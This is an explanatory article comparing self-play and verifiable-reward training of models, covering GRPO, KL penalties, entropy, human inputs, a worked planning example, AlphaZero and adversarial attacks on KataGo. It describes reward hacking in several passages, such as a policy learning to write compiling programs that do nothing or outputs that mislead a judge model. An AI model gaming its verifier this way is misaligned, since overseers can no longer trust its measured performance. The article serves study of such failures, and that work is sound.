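# Self-play and verifiable-reward training compared: data needs, verifiers and ways of collapsing

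## How a self-play or verifiable-reward loop works

Self-play and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) both train a model on its own attempts at a task. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In self-play, the opponents, tasks or comparison samples come from copies of the model, its earlier versions or another role it plays. In RLVR, the reward comes from a program that checks the outcome, either by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the model's code against tests. The two methods can overlap, as when a language model invents programming puzzles and then solves them, with a Python interpreter checking the solutions.

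Self-play is nearly as old as machine learning. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 improved partly by playing against itself, and Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached the level of strong human backgammon players the same way in the early 1990s. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces samples and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without any record of human games. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model, a network that predicts what people prefer, with a verification function. Lambert and colleagues acknowledged that others had already done this for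 mathematics alone. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero in *DeepSeek-R1*, a pretrained model that went straight into such training without first imitating any worked reasoning.

### The parts of the loop

Every system in this family trains a policy, a model that gives a probability distribution over the next action. For a language model, that action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A source supplies the policy with tasks or opponents. A verifier checks the result, the reward expresses the verdict as a number, and an update uses the reward to change the model's weights.

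In each turn of the loop, the source supplies a task, and the policy makes one or more complete attempts at it, called rollouts. The verifier checks each rollout, and the update makes the successful ones more likely and the others less likely. The updated policy then goes on to the next task. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with 10,400 such updates, each using 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 in total.

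Each part of the loop varies considerably between systems. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a general scheme for games in which the source is a population of policies. Each iteration trains a new policy against opponents from that population, adds it to the population, measures how the members perform against one another, and recomputes how often each should serve as an opponent. In *Tülu 3*, the source is a fixed file of 29,946 prompts, and the verifier is an answer match or a small program that tests whether a response obeys an instruction. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model invents tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver, while a code executor validates the tasks and checks the answers.

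*A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* (Tao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides the same cycle into four phases: acquiring experience, refining it, updating the model and evaluating it. Refinement is worth distinguishing from reward because a system may discard bad tasks or faulty solutions before any learning happens, and this filtering can matter as much as how the remaining ones are scored.

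The training data change at every turn of the loop because the policy that generates them changes, and this is much of the method's appeal. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions, sampled either from the initial model or from the current one. The two variants performed about equally early in training, but sampling from the current model later did clearly better. The changing data also carry a risk, because an error that the verifier misses makes similar errors more likely in the next batch.

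### From rewards to an update: GRPO

A raw reward is a poor guide to how much a rollout should change the model. A correct answer to a question that the model always gets right is no news, while a correct answer to one that it nearly always fails is worth a lot. Policy-gradient methods therefore work with an advantage: the reward minus a baseline, which stands for what the policy would have earned on average. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard and the algorithm behind *Tülu 3*, trains a second network to estimate that baseline, typically one about as large as the policy itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* and which most of the language-model papers use, drops the second network and takes the baseline from a group of rollouts on the same question:

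1. Sample G rollouts for one question. DeepSeek used 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for R1-Zero.
2. Score each rollout, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Compute each advantage as A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
4. Assign A_i to every token of rollout i. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable, tokens with a negative one less so.

If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct and earn 1 while the other 6 earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero. Rewards of 10 and 0, as in *Tülu 3*, or of 1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the normalization removes the offset and scale.

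When rewards are simply right or wrong, a rollout's normalized advantage depends only on whether it is correct and on the solve rate p, the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts. Li, Lan and Qi (2026) show in *When Right Meets Wrong* that this advantage is √((1−p)/p) for a correct rollout and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives that the gradient from a question includes a factor of √(p(1−p)), which is largest at a solve rate of one half.

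| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Factor √(p(1−p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

(A reader who checks these figures against a training log may find them slightly off. Some implementations divide by G − 1 when they compute the standard deviation, the convention in *SPPO* (2026), and the worked example then gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

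The first and last rows, where all 8 rollouts agree, matter most in practice. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, whether its answers were all right or all wrong. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that the formula doesn't divide zero by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) spells out. The problem gets worse as the model improves. In *DAPO* (2025), ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers training a 32-billion-parameter model found that the share of questions for which every rollout was correct kept rising, so fewer questions in each batch contributed to training. They responded by sampling until the batch held only questions with mixed results. Much of the design of proposer-solver loops likewise aims to keep giving the solver tasks from the middle rows.

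GRPO also limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a band around 1, usually 0.8 to 1.2. This band restricts increases for rare tokens more than for common ones. As the ByteDance group worked out, if a token starts at probability 0.01, GRPO stops rewarding increases past 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities can't exceed 1.

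Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts agree, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some implementations omit the division, but then a rare success on a hard question counts for less. Based on the table, a lone correct rollout in 8 gets 2.65 times the advantage of a correct one in an evenly split group; without the division, the ratio falls to 1.75. The original objective is also biased by response length. It averages over the tokens of each rollout, so each token of a long wrong answer takes a smaller penalty than a token of a short one. Dr. GRPO, a corrected version, targets the resulting drift towards longer responses, and the *DAPO* objective weights all tokens in a group equally.

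### The KL penalty and entropy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from that of a reference policy, usually the model before training. Many loops maximize the reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty comes from training on human preferences, where a policy trained only to maximize a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

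That argument is weaker when the verifier is a program, and practice varies. DeepSeek set β to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and to 0.001 for R1-Zero, where it also replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. The ByteDance group removed the penalty, reasoning that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits it because recent work had found its effect on reasoning tasks negligible or harmful. However, Lambert and colleagues trained against programmatic checks and still found that models that drifted further from the start typically scored lower on average across their whole set of evaluations. A broad assistant probably needs the penalty more than a specialist in competition mathematics does.

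Values of β from different papers are also hard to compare, because exact KL divergence is impractical to compute for long texts and each codebase estimates it differently. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four combinations of estimator and placement on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. GRPO's usual combination, which puts the estimate in the loss, produced a biased gradient but trained stably. Putting the same estimate in the reward led to collapse. A plain log-ratio estimate in the reward was the only combination with an unbiased gradient, and it produced better models.

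Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are, and computing it requires no reference policy. For the next token it is H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over the vocabulary. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when they split 99 to 1. A loop needs some entropy because GRPO learns from differences among rollouts, and identical rollouts have none. Training lowers entropy because updates make high-reward outputs more likely, so the policy tries fewer alternatives. In one logged run of a search agent in *What Broke & Why* (2026), entropy fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three factors that affect how fast entropy falls: the clipping band, how many updates reuse the same rollouts and how varied the training data are.

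### What people still supply

Papers in this field often advertise how little human data they use. The claim means something only next to a full list of what people can contribute:

- Rules or an environment: a program that determines what follows from an action, such as the rules of Go or a Python interpreter.
- Pretraining text: the corpus from which a language model learned before the loop began. For Llama 3 it ran to 15 trillion tokens.
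- Task prompts: the questions or instructions themselves, without solutions.
- Reference answers: the known results against which a verifier compares. They often need preparation. For the roughly 17,000 problems in the *DAPO* dataset, the team had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer became an integer, which a program can parse reliably.
- Demonstrations: worked solutions for the model to imitate. R1-Zero used none; its successor R1 began with thousands.
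- Preference labels: judgements about which of two responses is better. Another model can stand in for the people here, as when DeepSeek had its own V3 model judge response pairs for R1's helpfulness reward.
- Hand-written filters: format requirements, length limits and data gates, which decide whether a self-made task may enter the training pool at all.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al.) classifies training methods by the data they take from outside the model. Supervised fine-tuning takes questions, reasoning and answers, RLVR takes questions and answers, and the paper's own method takes none of these. The "zero" in "zero setting" means only that there are no demonstrations; a zero-setting run still uses tasks and answers. Despite the "zero data" in its title, the *Absolute Zero* method starts from a pretrained model and relies on a Python executor and on rules for what counts as a valid task.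 These are still human inputs, though they take less human work per training example than an answer key.

### The ways of failing

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It happens only when the verifier rewards outputs that don't meet the goal and training optimizes the policy enough to produce them.

Entropy collapse occurs when all rollouts on a task become so similar that they carry no learning signal. Consensus collapse occurs when rollouts converge on wrong answers. It is a risk in loops that use an intrinsic reward, which is computed from the model's own outputs, such as agreement among rollouts, with no outside check. The two can look the same during a run because the rollouts stop disagreeing in both cases.

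When a model makes its own tasks, the proposer can drift towards tasks that earn it reward but teach the solver nothing. GAN-style loops can lose variety through mode collapse, in which the generator narrows to a few outputs that satisfy the discriminator and leaves most of the target distribution uncovered.

Game-playing policies are usually measured by exploitability, which is how much a policy loses to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Game theorists call the ideal version of that opponent a best response. At a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. A policy can beat every earlier version of itself and still be far from equilibrium, because in a game with cycles, like rock-paper-scissors, beating the last opponent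 doesn't show that a policy is hard to beat.

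## Choosing a method: data, verifier and typical failure side by side

The table below compares ten kinds of training loop by what people have to supply, what checks the output and how training tends to go wrong. "Nobody" in the fourth column means people write no answers or demonstrations for the training tasks, though the starting model's training data may still include plenty of both.

| Method | Starting model | Who supplies tasks | Who supplies answers or demonstrations | Verifier | Characteristic failure |
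|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style game loops | Random weights | The game | Nobody | Game rules | Exploitable strategy |
| Language models playing rule-scored games | Pretrained | The game, with a copy as opponent | Nobody | Game rules | Tricks that work only in that game |
| Proof-checked loops | Trained on a proof language | People, often with a proposer | Nobody | Proof checker | Proposer degeneration |
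| Zero-setting RLVR | Pretrained | People | People: final answers or tests | Answer match or test run | Entropy collapse; reward hacking |
| Proposer-solver with code execution | Pretrained | Proposer | Interpreter | Interpreter | Proposer degeneration |
| Proposer-solver grounded in documents or search | Pretrained | Proposer, from documents | Documents | Match with the document's answer | Unclear questions, wrong answer keys |
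| Majority-vote and confidence rewards | Pretrained | People or proposer | Nobody | Agreement or confidence | Consensus collapse |
| Self-judged loops | Pretrained, often instruction-tuned | People or proposer | Nobody | Judge model | Reward hacking by length, format or tone |
| GAN-style imitation of human text | Pretrained or fine-tuned | People | People: demonstrations | Discriminator | Mode collapse |
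| GAN-style proposer against solver | Pretrained | Adversarial proposer | Proposer, by planting known errors | Learned opponent | One role overpowering the other |

Many systems fit two rows, and which verifier they use is not always clear from their names. R-Zero has a proposer and a solver, as *Absolute Zero* does, but it treats the majority answer among the solver's rollouts as correct (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*). The solver can therefore earn full reward when the majority is wrong, which puts it at risk of consensus collapse. The GAN-style rows also overlap with RLVR. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) uses RLVR to train a detector of hallucinations (fluent but unsupported statements) on the output of an evolving generator.

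### The order of decisions

Four questions narrow the choice of method. The first is about the verifier because it's the hardest part to replace. A model can invent tasks, and an interpreter can often compute their answers, but without a sound check, you can't tell whether training is improving the model or letting it drift.

Programs that check outcomes differ in how much they can establish. A proof checker decides whether a proof is valid, while a test suite covers only the inputs someone thought of. Answer matching needs a final answer in a predictable format, as does voting. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that many general tasks lack a rule for extracting and comparing answers, so votes can't be counted. For those tasks, a judge model is mostly the only option left, which is one reason self-play research concentrates on tasks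 that programs can check. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) documents this imbalance in a literature survey.

They also tested nine models as judges on 150 annotated cases in which length, formatting or tone could mislead. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36 to 54 percent without a rubric (a written list of criteria) and from 64 to 84 percent with one. A team without a programmatic check should therefore start by writing a rubric. Even with a rubric, the best judge got about one case in six wrong. Everyday error rates should be lower because these cases were picked to be misleading, but training pushes a policy towards outputs that mislead its judge.

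If a program can check the outcome, the choice next depends on whether tasks already exist. A large set with a good spread of difficulty is the simplest option because it needs no proposer, which avoids the risk of the proposer degenerating. A proposer is worth adding when the set is too small, or when the model already solves nearly all or almost none of the tasks in it.

Existing tasks remain useful after a proposer takes over. Yu, Mou and colleagues had several large models write 1,000 queries under different conditions and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. Queries written with prompts that drew on an entire pool of 175 seed instructions scored 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the pool itself. The experiment shows that a small pool can broaden a proposer's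 output, but because no model was trained on these queries, it doesn't show whether the added variety helps a solver learn.

The third consideration is which answers and demonstrations are available. Zero-setting RLVR suits tasks with known answers or tests. For other tasks, a source outside the model may still supply the answers. An interpreter can run a program and record its output, and a document may already contain the answer to a question about it. He and colleagues call rewards from such sources external, as opposed to intrinsic. One of their examples, Nemotron-CrossThink, turns question-and-answer material from the web into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. If there are no known answers and no outside source, rewards can still be based on the model's own votes or confidence, but the gains tend to come early. Yu, Mou and colleagues show a run in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B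 trained on its own selected answers. Its score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three iterations, after which further rounds added little or lowered it.

A full set of demonstrations allows ordinary imitation or a GAN-style loop, but a small batch can help almost any method. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) needed a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover to grade invented problems, but the model produced a readable grade only 54.7 percent of the time. Fine-tuning it on 2,048 examples made with GPT-4.1 mini raised that to over 99 percent. In that case, using some demonstrations was better than avoiding them all to keep a "zero" label.

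The last question is how much harm it would do to reward a wrong output (a false acceptance). A false acceptance reinforces a mistake, while a false rejection mostly wastes a good rollout. The harm grows with the length of the training run and with how much people rely on the result unchecked. Voting may be good enough for a short run whose outputs somebody reviews. Code that will run unsupervised justifies a stronger check, even if it covers fewer tasks.

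Formal proof offers the strongest check, but Lean, a programming language for mathematics, verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem. Bailey and colleagues sampled 5,000 problems that software had translated into Lean and removed those that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable because of a translation error, which left 3,323. That filter catches problems that translation made impossible, but one that became trivially easy would pass, and the solver would be rewarded for proving a statement that doesn't match the original problem.

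### What "zero" means, and what it leaves out

The word "zero" has at least three meanings in this literature. In AlphaZero it means no human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from random weights and gave the program the rules of each game, which also determined the winner. But they adjusted one setting by hand for each game, scaling the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves.

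The "Zero" in R1-Zero means that the model was given no worked reasoning after pretraining, though the pretraining text surely included many worked solutions. *Absolute Zero* also drops the supplied questions and answers, but it starts from a pretrained model, and that alone makes it depend on far more human material than AlphaZero does.

Checking Zhao and colleagues' method against the list of human inputs gives the following:

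- Rules or environment: a Python interpreter. People also designed the three task types, which are predicting a program's output, finding an input that yields a given output, and writing a program from examples. The choice matters: a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.8 on the benchmarks with all three types and 43.3 with output prediction alone.
- Pretraining text: everything behind the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The same procedure added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-7B-Coder and 3.2 to Llama-3.1-8B, so what a model read beforehand probably accounts for a good part of the result.
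- Task prompts: no task set. There is one seed program, which simply returns its input, and Zhao and colleagues note that the base model could start without it. The hand-written instructions to the proposer do more work. They suggest data structures such as trees, heaps and graphs, and techniques such as recursion and dynamic programming.
- Reference answers: none written by people, since the interpreter computes them.
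- Demonstrations and preference labels: none.
- Hand-written filters: a proposed program must run without errors, give the same output twice and avoid 15 listed Python modules. A format rule sets the reward at −1 for a badly formatted response and −0.5 for a wrong but well-formatted one.

"Zero data" is accurate only in the narrow sense that nobody collected pairs of tasks and answers. The interpreter matters most for choosing a method. Most fields have no equivalent, so a team that wants to train a model to write legal summaries can't use this method simply by leaving out its data.

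The "zero data" label is still popular. The subtitle of *J-Zero* (2026) describes self-evolution from zero data with a challenger, a solver and a judge, which raises the question of where the judge's standards come from. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) lists a pretrained model and a reward function among its algorithm's requirements. If that function is a model trained on human preferences, the method still relies indirectly on human preference labels.

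Self-play can also start without a pretrained model. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) start two networks from random weights. One writes short programs for a minimal computer, and the other learns to predict the bytes those programs print. Neither network trains on natural data, yet the second one's predictions of real text, images and music improve steadily as the computing budget grows. People still designed the machine and chose the program-writing network's reward after trying several at small scale. They also tuned the settings on validation data from web text and DNA, which Cowsik and colleagues acknowledge as limited leakage. The work is a proof of concept about prediction, and its networks cannot yet replace a pretrained model in the loops above.

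### A worked choice

Suppose a company has its own programming language and wants a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters to write correct programs in it. The company has a compiler, unlabelled documentation and 200 task descriptions that its experts wrote without solutions.

The compiler can check only part of the outcome. It rejects malformed code but accepts a well-formed program that does nothing, and a model rewarded for compiling would soon learn to write such programs. (In Lean the compiler alone would be enough, because a proof that compiles is a valid proof.) The company therefore needs tests that run the compiled program on known inputs. The best use of the experts' time is probably to write tests for their 200 tasks, ahead of solutions or more tasks.

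A team with few tasks still has to keep some out of training to measure progress. Setting aside 100 is reasonable, though a test that size can reveal only big improvements. If the model passes half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so its score could be 10 points too high or too low. With only 50 held-out tasks, the standard error would be 7 points.

A run as long as R1-Zero's, with 10,400 updates of 32 questions each, would return to each of the other 100 tasks 3,328 times. Training may still work despite this repetition, since Zhao and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning on one example nearly matched training on thousands. Plain RLVR on the 100 tasks is easy to try, and without it the team couldn't tell whether a proposer had helped.

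The company has no answers beyond the tests, but it can compute them. A proposer can read a page of documentation and write a task, a reference program and some inputs, and running the program gives the expected outputs. The company therefore belongs in the code-execution row, with the documentation as source material. Questions answered directly in the documentation would also be easy to mark, but they would train the model to recall the manual rather than write programs.

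The plan then looks like this:

1. Write tests for all 200 tasks and lock 100 of the tasks away.
2. Sample 8 programs for each of the other 100 and record the solve rates.
3. Run plain RLVR on the tasks with mixed results.
4. If progress stalls, add the proposer. Show it a page of documentation and up to five of the training tasks each time.
5. Admit a new task only if its reference program compiles, gives the same output twice, and is neither too easy nor too hard for the solver.
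6. Have an expert read 50 randomly chosen admitted tasks at regular intervals.

The plan could fail at the second step. The base model has presumably never seen the language, and if it fails all 800 attempts, every advantage is zero and reinforcement learning can't begin. The documentation could then serve as prompt text or further pretraining data, and a few dozen expert solutions to imitate might help more than any reinforcement learning loop.

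The evidence for the fourth step is mixed. R-Few, a system by Yu, Liang and colleagues, shows its proposer up to five human-written examples at a time and also trains its solver on such examples. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 56.7 on mathematics and general reasoning, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero. However, that result used about 11,600 examples, 5 percent of a 232,000-example dataset. The smallest pool they tried held about 2,300, which is 23 times what this team has for training. A 100-task test would also be too noisy to detect a three-point gain.

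Zhao and colleagues benefited less from human material. When they filled the starting task buffer with programs from LeetCode, a site of coding exercises, coding scores rose early but levelled off at about the same point as before, and mathematics scores were lower. This may not conflict with the R-Few result, because R-Few uses its human examples throughout training, while the LeetCode programs only started the process. R-Few also relies on majority votes for the answers to its invented questions, so the human examples may be correcting errors that an interpreter would have caught. If so, the company's 100 tasks will help its proposer less than the R-Few scores suggest.

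The documentation might help more. Yu, Liang and colleagues list scores for SPICE, a loop that draws both questions and answers from a collection of documents. With a 4-billion-parameter model, SPICE scored 51.4 and R-Few with its larger pool scored 50.7. With an 8-billion-parameter model, SPICE scored 55.4 and R-Few 56.7. They copied SPICE's scores from its own paper instead of rerunning it, so differences of a point or so mean little. But SPICE came close to R-Few using documents and no expert tasks, while R-Few had thousands of human examples. That is encouraging for a company with a full manual and few tasks.

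Bailey and colleagues offer another use for tasks the model never solves. For each unproved theorem, their proposer writes a simpler, related one, and a third role grades how relevant and clean it is. The company could also treat its unsolved tasks as targets. This may suit 100 tasks better than using them as examples of style, because each target gives the proposer something specific to work towards. It also requires a judge model, which needs a rubric and some supervision.

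The last consideration is how much harm a false acceptance would do. Running the reference program guarantees that the expected outputs match that program, but not that the program matches the description the proposer wrote. If the two differ, a solver that correctly follows the description would fail the tests, and one that guesses the program would pass. The expert checks for this mismatch in the sixth step. If none of 50 randomly chosen tasks is faulty, the true share of faulty tasks is probably below 6 percent (3 divided by 50, the usual approximation for a 95 percent bound). That may be tolerable if colleagues review the model's code before it runs. If the code goes straight into production, the company should keep using expert-written tests, even though the training set will be smaller.

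## Games: AlphaZero-style loops

DeepMind built the first AlphaZero-style loop, AlphaGo Zero, for Go in 2017 and extended it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) later that year as AlphaZero. Both programs start from random weights and get their training targets from a search through possible continuations instead of the records of human games that the original AlphaGo used.

### One turn of the loop

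The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every move, along with a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates the final result for the player to move. With random weights, both outputs are worthless. Silver and colleagues improve them with Monte Carlo tree search, in a loop that runs as follows:

1. From the current position, walk down the tree of continuations explored so far, choosing the move with the highest PUCT score at each step.
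2. On reaching a position that is new to the tree, run the network on it to get move probabilities and a value.
3. Carry that value back up the path, updating the visit count N and the average value Q of every move along it.
4. After 800 of these simulations, pick a move at random in proportion to its visits. Both sides choose their moves this way.
5. When the game ends, score it by the rules: z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
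6. Train the network on the positions from these games, then play more games with the updated network.

PUCT stands for "predictor plus upper confidence bound applied to trees". In the form that AlphaGo Zero used, the score of a move a is

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N_total / (1 + N(a))

where P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N_total is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c sets how strongly the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely visited. With c = 1 and 16 visits so far, three moves might look like this:

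| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The next simulation tries C, although the network gave it the lowest probability. If that simulation returns a value of −0.25, C's average drops to −0.05 and its score to about 0.09, and the search goes back to A.

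The visit counts then become a training target. If 800 simulations end with 400 visits to A, 160 to B and 240 to C, the target distribution π is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The loss for the position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

where k is a small constant and the last term keeps the network's weights θ from growing large. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second is 1.19 with the network's original probabilities and would fall to its minimum of 1.03 if they matched the target. Training therefore shifts probability from A and B to C, which the network had underrated, and the next search starts from a better guess.

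An AlphaZero-style loop can give each move its own target because the search compares alternatives at every position without waiting for the game to finish. GRPO instead gives every token of a rollout the same advantage.

### The results of 2017

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. It then won 100 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network, which DeepMind trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger predecessor than AlphaGo Lee, by 89 games to 11.

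Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game and then played matches of 100 games at one minute per move:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Match opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

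The training times look short because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network. Generating the chess games alone would have taken a single chip about five years.

Chess programmers objected that the fixed minute per move and 1-gigabyte memory table handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind answered with a 1,000-game match under tournament conditions, published in *Science* in 2018, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero did this while searching far fewer positions than Stockfish. In the 2017 tests, it examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

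The Go result is less clear-cut. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero without using the symmetries of the Go board, which AlphaGo Zero had used to turn each position into eight training examples. But AlphaZero beat only the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and Silver and colleagues did not try to match AlphaGo Zero's longer run.

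### Why games need no human examples or judge

The rules of a game determine who won, so the loop needs no reward model. The value output v is a learned estimate of the outcome, but training corrects it against the result of every finished game.

The rules also let the program compute exactly what follows from any move. Search can then find better moves than the network's first guess, and these replace demonstrations from experts. This mattered most in Go because, according to *Learning to Play*, nobody had found successful hand-written heuristics, so a program had to learn from human games or its own.

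A zero-sum score makes a copy of the program a useful opponent. One side's gain is the other's loss, so two copies can't both raise their reward by cooperating. In a negotiation where both sides can profit, two copies could settle on a private convention that no outsider would follow. A copy is also always evenly matched, so each side wins about half of the decisive games, the solve rate at which the program learns most.

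Few tasks outside games offer all of this. AlphaProof applies the method to formal mathematics, where a proof checker replaces the rules of the game. A customer-service conversation can't be simulated this way, because no rule determines what the customer will say next.

Even in games, people choose how to score the results. AlphaZero's designers counted chess and shogi games that ran too long as draws, and scored Go by the Tromp-Taylor rules, a simple convention for computers that treats every stone still on the board as alive. A later attack on a Go program exploited that convention.

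### Why beating yourself isn't enough

Suppose each new policy in rock-paper-scissors is trained as a best response to the previous one, with a win scoring 1 and a loss −1. The first plays rock, the second paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each policy after the first beats its predecessor in every game, so the logged win rate would stay at 100 percent indefinitely. Yet every policy has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. Each new policy would also pass the test used in AlphaGo Zero, which promoted a new network if it won at least 55 percent of its games against the current best one.

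Averaging the policies gives a much better strategy. Suppose a player picks one of the first n policies at random before each game:

| Policies averaged | Rock, paper, scissors | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Paper | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Any | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | Paper | 1/4 |
| 5 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | Paper | 1/5 |
| 100 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | Paper | 1/100 |

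The three counts never differ by more than one, so the exploitability of the average is at most 1/n and shrinks towards zero, even though the latest policy never improves. In other games, averaging a chain of responses to the latest opponent may not work. Fictitious play, where each new policy responds to the average of all earlier ones, is safer because its average converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

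Zhang and colleagues call a game non-transitive if A can beat B and B can beat C, but A cannot beat C. Whether this matters for a strong Go program was an open question. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier argument that real games become more transitive as skill increases. If that were true of Go, training a program only against its latest version would do little harm at the top level.

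### AlphaStar's league

Strategies in StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game with hidden information, form obvious cycles, since an early attack beats a player who invests in the economy but fails against one who invests in defence. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) dealt with these cycles by training a league of policies. Its main agents played against themselves and against saved copies of every agent in the league, and they more often faced the opponents that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, were trained only to find weaknesses, some in the current main agents and others in the league as a whole. The main agents then trained against the strategies the exploiters found.

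Even with the league, AlphaStar still needed human games. It first learned to imitate strong human players from 971,000 replays, and imitation alone put it above about 84 percent of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind also penalized it for moving far from the imitation policy and sometimes rewarded it for following human build orders. The final version ranked above 99.8 percent of players. The replays made exploration practical, because random play would almost never produce a plan that takes thousands of actions to succeed.

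AlphaStar's league took a lot of compute, with 12 agents each training on 32 TPUs for 44 days. It protects the main agents only against weaknesses that the exploiter agents find.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go programs mostly continued to train only against themselves. KataGo, the strongest open-source one, follows AlphaZero's recipe with added training targets and some hand-written input features. Wang and colleagues trained programs solely to beat it, and could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

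Victim-play trains an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, and the adversary learns only from its own moves. During its tree search, the adversary predicts the victim's replies with KataGo's network instead of its own. It starts from random weights, so it would at first lose every game against a strong victim. Training therefore starts against an early KataGo checkpoint, moves on to later ones, and then gives the victim more search.

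The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, those stones kept the territory from counting for KataGo, so the adversary won on points. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. After KataGo was patched with a simple rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

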